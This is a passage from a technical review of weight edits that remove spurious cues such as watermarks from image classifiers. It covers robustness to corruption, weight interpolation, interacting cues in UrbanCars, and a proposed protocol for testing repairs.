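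Two flaws in the study probably had little effect on the main finding. The training pictures came from the same ImageNet validation set that ImageNet-C corrupts, but each edit used only 0.2% of that set on average, and at most 1%. This overlap should help the edited networks, so it can't explain why they did worse. Brown and colleagues also chose each edit's settings and stopping point by its accuracy on the uncorrupted restyled pictures, which makes the starting accuracy slightly too high and the edited-task penalty slightly too large.

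A larger limitation is that none of these edits removed an artifact cue. They taught networks to accept a road covered in snow or a mountain in autumn colours. A blurred watermark may behave quite differently, because blur weakens the watermark as well as the object.

### Newer tests of edited vision models

The study dates from 2023. More recent evaluations have concentrated on whether an edit disturbs unrelated predictions, usually on uncorrupted pictures.

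Ordinary test images are a weak check for harm from an edit, because most are easy and the model can get somewhat worse without changing its answers. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* therefore uses 2,071 images on which the original model was close to undecided, drawn from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches. It also tests whether an edit made from one misclassified image corrects similar ones, including 860 images in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 with stage lighting.

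Nearly every method could correct the model's prediction for the one picture it was given, but correcting predictions for similar pictures without changing those for unrelated ones was much harder. Low-rank adaptation preserved unrelated predictions but corrected few similar pictures, and the closed-form update that Meng and colleagues developed for language models also generalised poorly. This is only weak evidence against rewriting, because each edit started from a picture and its label, without the matched clean picture that rewriting normally uses.

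By late 2026, language models could make such edits themselves. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models tools for inspecting and changing a classifier's weights, but no gradients. The five models made more than 2,600 edits. Some moved a bird species or another narrow category to a different class, while others corrected a confusion between classes or repaired errors on sketches. The study scored the edits on held-out pictures from the same datasets, so it tested repairs for sketches on new sketches but not on blurred ones.

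Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that accuracy after these edits was still three to four points below the unedited network's. The difficulty comes partly from the network being edited. Ropinski and Kranz trained some classifiers to be easier to edit by simulating a small change to the last layer during training. They penalised the network if the change failed on new pictures of the same concept or altered predictions for other concepts. On one task, correcting confusions among 30 groups of ImageNet classes, this training raised Astra's net score from 0.46 to 0.79. It made little difference on average where ordinary networks were already easy to edit.

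Li, Cai and colleagues looked at edits meant to cancel a shift. They planted faults such as inverted colours, a rotated input or flipped filters, and asked a Claude Opus 5.5 agent to find and undo them by changing the weights. Their measure is the same kind of ratio as the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{edit}}-s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{reference}}-s_{\text{faulty}}},$$

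where $s_{\text{reference}}$ is the score of the fault-free model. The agent recovered at least 80% of the lost score in 123 of 162 faulty models, and it left all 21 fault-free models alone.

Inverted colours show why this can work so well. If the network receives $x'=1-x$ instead of $x$, reversing the signs of a layer's weights and adding a constant restores its original output, because $Wx=-Wx'+W\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Blur has no exact inverse because it removes some of the detail.

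Requiring an edit to leave every other prediction unchanged is much stricter than requiring it to keep accuracy high. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), one task was to make a cat-or-dog classifier call pugs cats through a low-rank change to a single layer, without changing any other prediction. None of the four attempts passed. *X-Edit* (2026), a method for medical vision transformers, limits its changes to directions that do not affect a chosen set of anchor pictures. Because this constraint protects only what the anchors contain, the method also checks for damage on a separate test set. The paper mentions new imaging equipment as one source of the errors it aims to correct, so a natural further test would use pictures from a scanner not represented among the anchors.

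These evaluations add better ways to detect side effects, but none replaces the 2023 corruption tests. They do not show whether an edit that stops a network from relying on a watermark in sharp photographs also does so in degraded ones.

### Mixing the old and new weights

If an edit costs too much robustness, one can apply only part of it. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, introduced a method called PAINT that does this for CLIP. It fine-tunes the model on a task it does badly, then mixes the original weights $W$ with the fine-tuned weights $W'$, as Brown and colleagues later did with the snow edit:

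$$W_\alpha=(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W'=W+\alpha(W'-W).$$

The user tries several values of $\alpha$ and picks one using held-out pictures from both the new task and the tasks the model should keep doing well. In one example, the new task for CLIP was recognizing the handwritten digits of MNIST. At an $\alpha$ of about 0.25, accuracy on the digits rose by around 50 points, with a negligible loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects.

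Ilharco and colleagues also used PAINT against typographic attacks. Accuracy rose by 41 points on real photographs of objects with misleading labels, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The fine-tuning data contained none of the object classes in those photographs. They found that the method worked less well on ResNets and small models.

A partial edit can keep most of the benefit because a prediction changes only when one class overtakes another. Suppose a watermark adds 6 to the score for "carton", and the correct class would lead by 4 without it. If the full edit removes the watermark's effect and the score changes in proportion to the edit strength $\alpha$, the remaining effect is $6(1-\alpha)$, and the prediction becomes correct once $\alpha$ exceeds one third. Suppose the full edit also takes 2 points from the correct class on a clean picture of a book jacket, where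 that class leads by 1. That prediction becomes wrong once $\alpha$ exceeds one half. Any value between a third and a half therefore corrects the first prediction and leaves the second correct.

Now suppose blur halves both leads but leaves the effects of the watermark and the edit unchanged. The watermarked picture then requires an $\alpha$ above two thirds and the book jacket requires one below a quarter, so no value works for both. The value chosen on sharp pictures fails on both. A user who expects poor photographs should include some in the set used to choose $\alpha$.

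Brown and colleagues' method, *single-layer interpolation*, fine-tunes one layer on labeled data and then applies this kind of mixing to that layer's old and new weights. They tested it on CLIP with handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers in street photographs (SVHN) and distance estimation in driving scenes (KITTI).

On MNIST and house numbers, full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between the new task and ordinary ImageNet accuracy than changing a single layer. On the distance task, changing one later layer could do better. For every task, changing at least some of the individual layers kept more accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures (ImageNet-C) than full fine-tuning did. This happened only when $\alpha$ was close to 1 on MNIST and house numbers, but at every value tested on the distance task. Changing other layers gave worse results than full fine-tuning, so restricting a change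 to one layer doesn't guarantee robustness.

Accuracy on the corrupted pictures generally fell as $\alpha$ rose. Mixing can therefore reduce this loss, but only by weakening the edit. These tasks also differ from artifact repair because the model had to learn something new. A watermark repair only needs to suppress a response, which may take a smaller change.

### When one repair exposes another cue

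A shift can also change which misleading cues are present. UrbanCars, a set of composite car pictures by Li and colleagues, can be used to measure this. The task is to tell typically urban cars from typically rural ones. In training, the background and a second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6% on pictures that matched the training set's proportions. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.2 points when only the second object was. When both were unusual, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate drops combined. The network could still use one cue when the other was unusual, so testing them one at a time greatly understated how much it relied on them.

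Training against one cue often increased the loss from the other. Earlier figures showed this for a method given only background labels. When the same method was given only labels for the second object, it nearly eliminated the loss from an unusual object but increased the loss from an unusual background from 15.4 to 31.4 points. Retraining only the last layer increased the background loss less, to 19.1 points, but left most of the original problem in place.

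The effect was much weaker for the ImageNet watermark. When Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on watermarked pictures, the accuracy lost to changed backgrounds rose only from 5.2 to 5.3 points, and the loss from changed textures stayed almost the same. Training against texture raised the watermark's advantage for cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that is a difference of only three pictures out of 50. Severe trade-offs are therefore possible but not inevitable.

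These experiments used altered training pictures, reweighted data and retraining, not rewriting, pruning or any other direct weight edit. The difference matters because retraining can teach the network to use the second cue. If the background no longer helps but the second object still matches the label, giving the object more weight reduces the training error. A rewrite that maps one picture's activations to another's uses no labels, so it lacks this training signal.

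A direct edit could still make the second cue more harmful without increasing its weight. In an invented example, the car contributes 1 to the correct class, and each cue, the background and a second object, adds 1.5 when it is typical and subtracts 1.5 when it is unusual. With a typical background and an unusual object, the total is $1+1.5-1.5=1$, and the prediction is correct. If an edit removes the background's contribution, the background no longer offsets the unusual object, so the total falls to $1-1.5=-0.5$ and the prediction is wrong.

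The usual remedy is to address all known cues together. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a small classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On UrbanCars, this cut the accuracy loss when both cues were unusual to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the losses from watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time. The method requires knowing what the cues are, but not which pictures contain them.

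### Cues that persist inside the network

*Inference Dynamics*, the November 2026 study by Wang and Lu, is about a different kind of persistence. The experiment was narrower than the subtitle could suggest. TheLINE "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which refers to classifiers, could be read to mean that a network still relies on a watermark after someone has erased it from the photograph.

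The cues were the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and the backgrounds and second objects in UrbanCars. For each picture, they made a copy with one cue removed or replaced and the bird or car unchanged. They kept only the pairs in which this change lowered the score of the class the network had originally predicted. They then ran the original picture through the network and applied the layer-by-layer replacement described earlier. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones.

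The same cue continued to influence the network in the same run. The main experiments did not show the network switching to a different cue.

Wang and Lu call the point after which local replacement stays ineffective *lock-in*. It occurred in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network. Its median depth was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, but the depth varied considerably from picture to picture. Correcting the activations before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction made afterwards.

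They then trained a small module to choose a layer for each picture and rebuild the activations at the cue's location as if the cue were absent. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The classifier's weights stayed fixed, so this did not test direct weight edits either. The module also needs a mask for every new picture showing where the cue is.

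Lock-in is another reason for weight edits to match activations across the whole image, as Santurkar and colleagues did, and not only where the cue appears.

### A protocol for testing a repair

A useful test of a weight repair needs more than one set of images. The table lists five, and each row compares the repaired network with the original.

| Test pictures | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Classes that supplied no exemplars, with and without the cue | Share of the artifact gap closed, for each class |
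| New forms of the cue, such as other words, scripts, sizes and positions | Share of the gap closed, for each form |
| Corrupted pictures, with and without the cue | Loss on clean pictures, and share of the gap closed at each strength |
| Pictures with other known cues, alone and in combination | Change in the accuracy lost to each cue |
| Pictures in which the edited concept is legitimate evidence | Share of previously correct predictions that become wrong |

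The layer, the strength of the edit and $\alpha$ should be chosen without using the classes or forms of the cue reserved for testing. Otherwise the test measures how well the repair was tuned to those images. Several forms are necessary because success with one is weak evidence of success with the others. For instance, the unit-pruning method of Linhardt and colleagues could suppress a small pixel mark but failed when the cue was blur or a colour shift.

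The order in which pictures are watermarked and corrupted matters. Pasting a watermark onto a photograph and then blurring both imitates a marked picture that someone later compressed or photographed again. Blurring first imitates a website that stamps a sharp mark on a poor photograph. The second version is probably harder, because the object is less clear while the watermark keeps its full strength. If blur has made the watermark unreadable, there may be hardly any gap left to close, which makes the ratio unreliable, so the raw accuracies should appear beside it.

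The UrbanCars result is a reason to test other cues in combination. For a carton classifier, one could take pictures with and without the watermark, on usual and unusual backgrounds, and measure accuracy on all four combinations before and after the edit. If accuracy falls on unmarked pictures with unusual backgrounds, the edit has made that weakness worse, whether or not the network gives backgrounds more weight.

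The last row is where a well-aimed edit is most likely to do harm. For a text repair, the pictures would include book jackets, web sites and packages that differ only in their labels. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the share of previously correct answers that an edit makes wrong. It also tests the model on other findings in the same scan and checks whether an edit causes errors on a patient's later scans. Tests of a skin-lesion repair could likewise check that an edit for plasters leaves the response to the lesion intact, and could follow the same lesion across several photographs.

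Counting individual changes also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an edit breaks 30 of 1,000 predictions and fixes ten others, so accuracy falls by two points, or 20 pictures. If the two accuracies of about 80% came from separate sets of 1,000 pictures, the standard error of their difference would be about 18 pictures, so the fall could easily be chance. Because both networks saw the same pictures, only the 40 changed predictions contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about six pictures.
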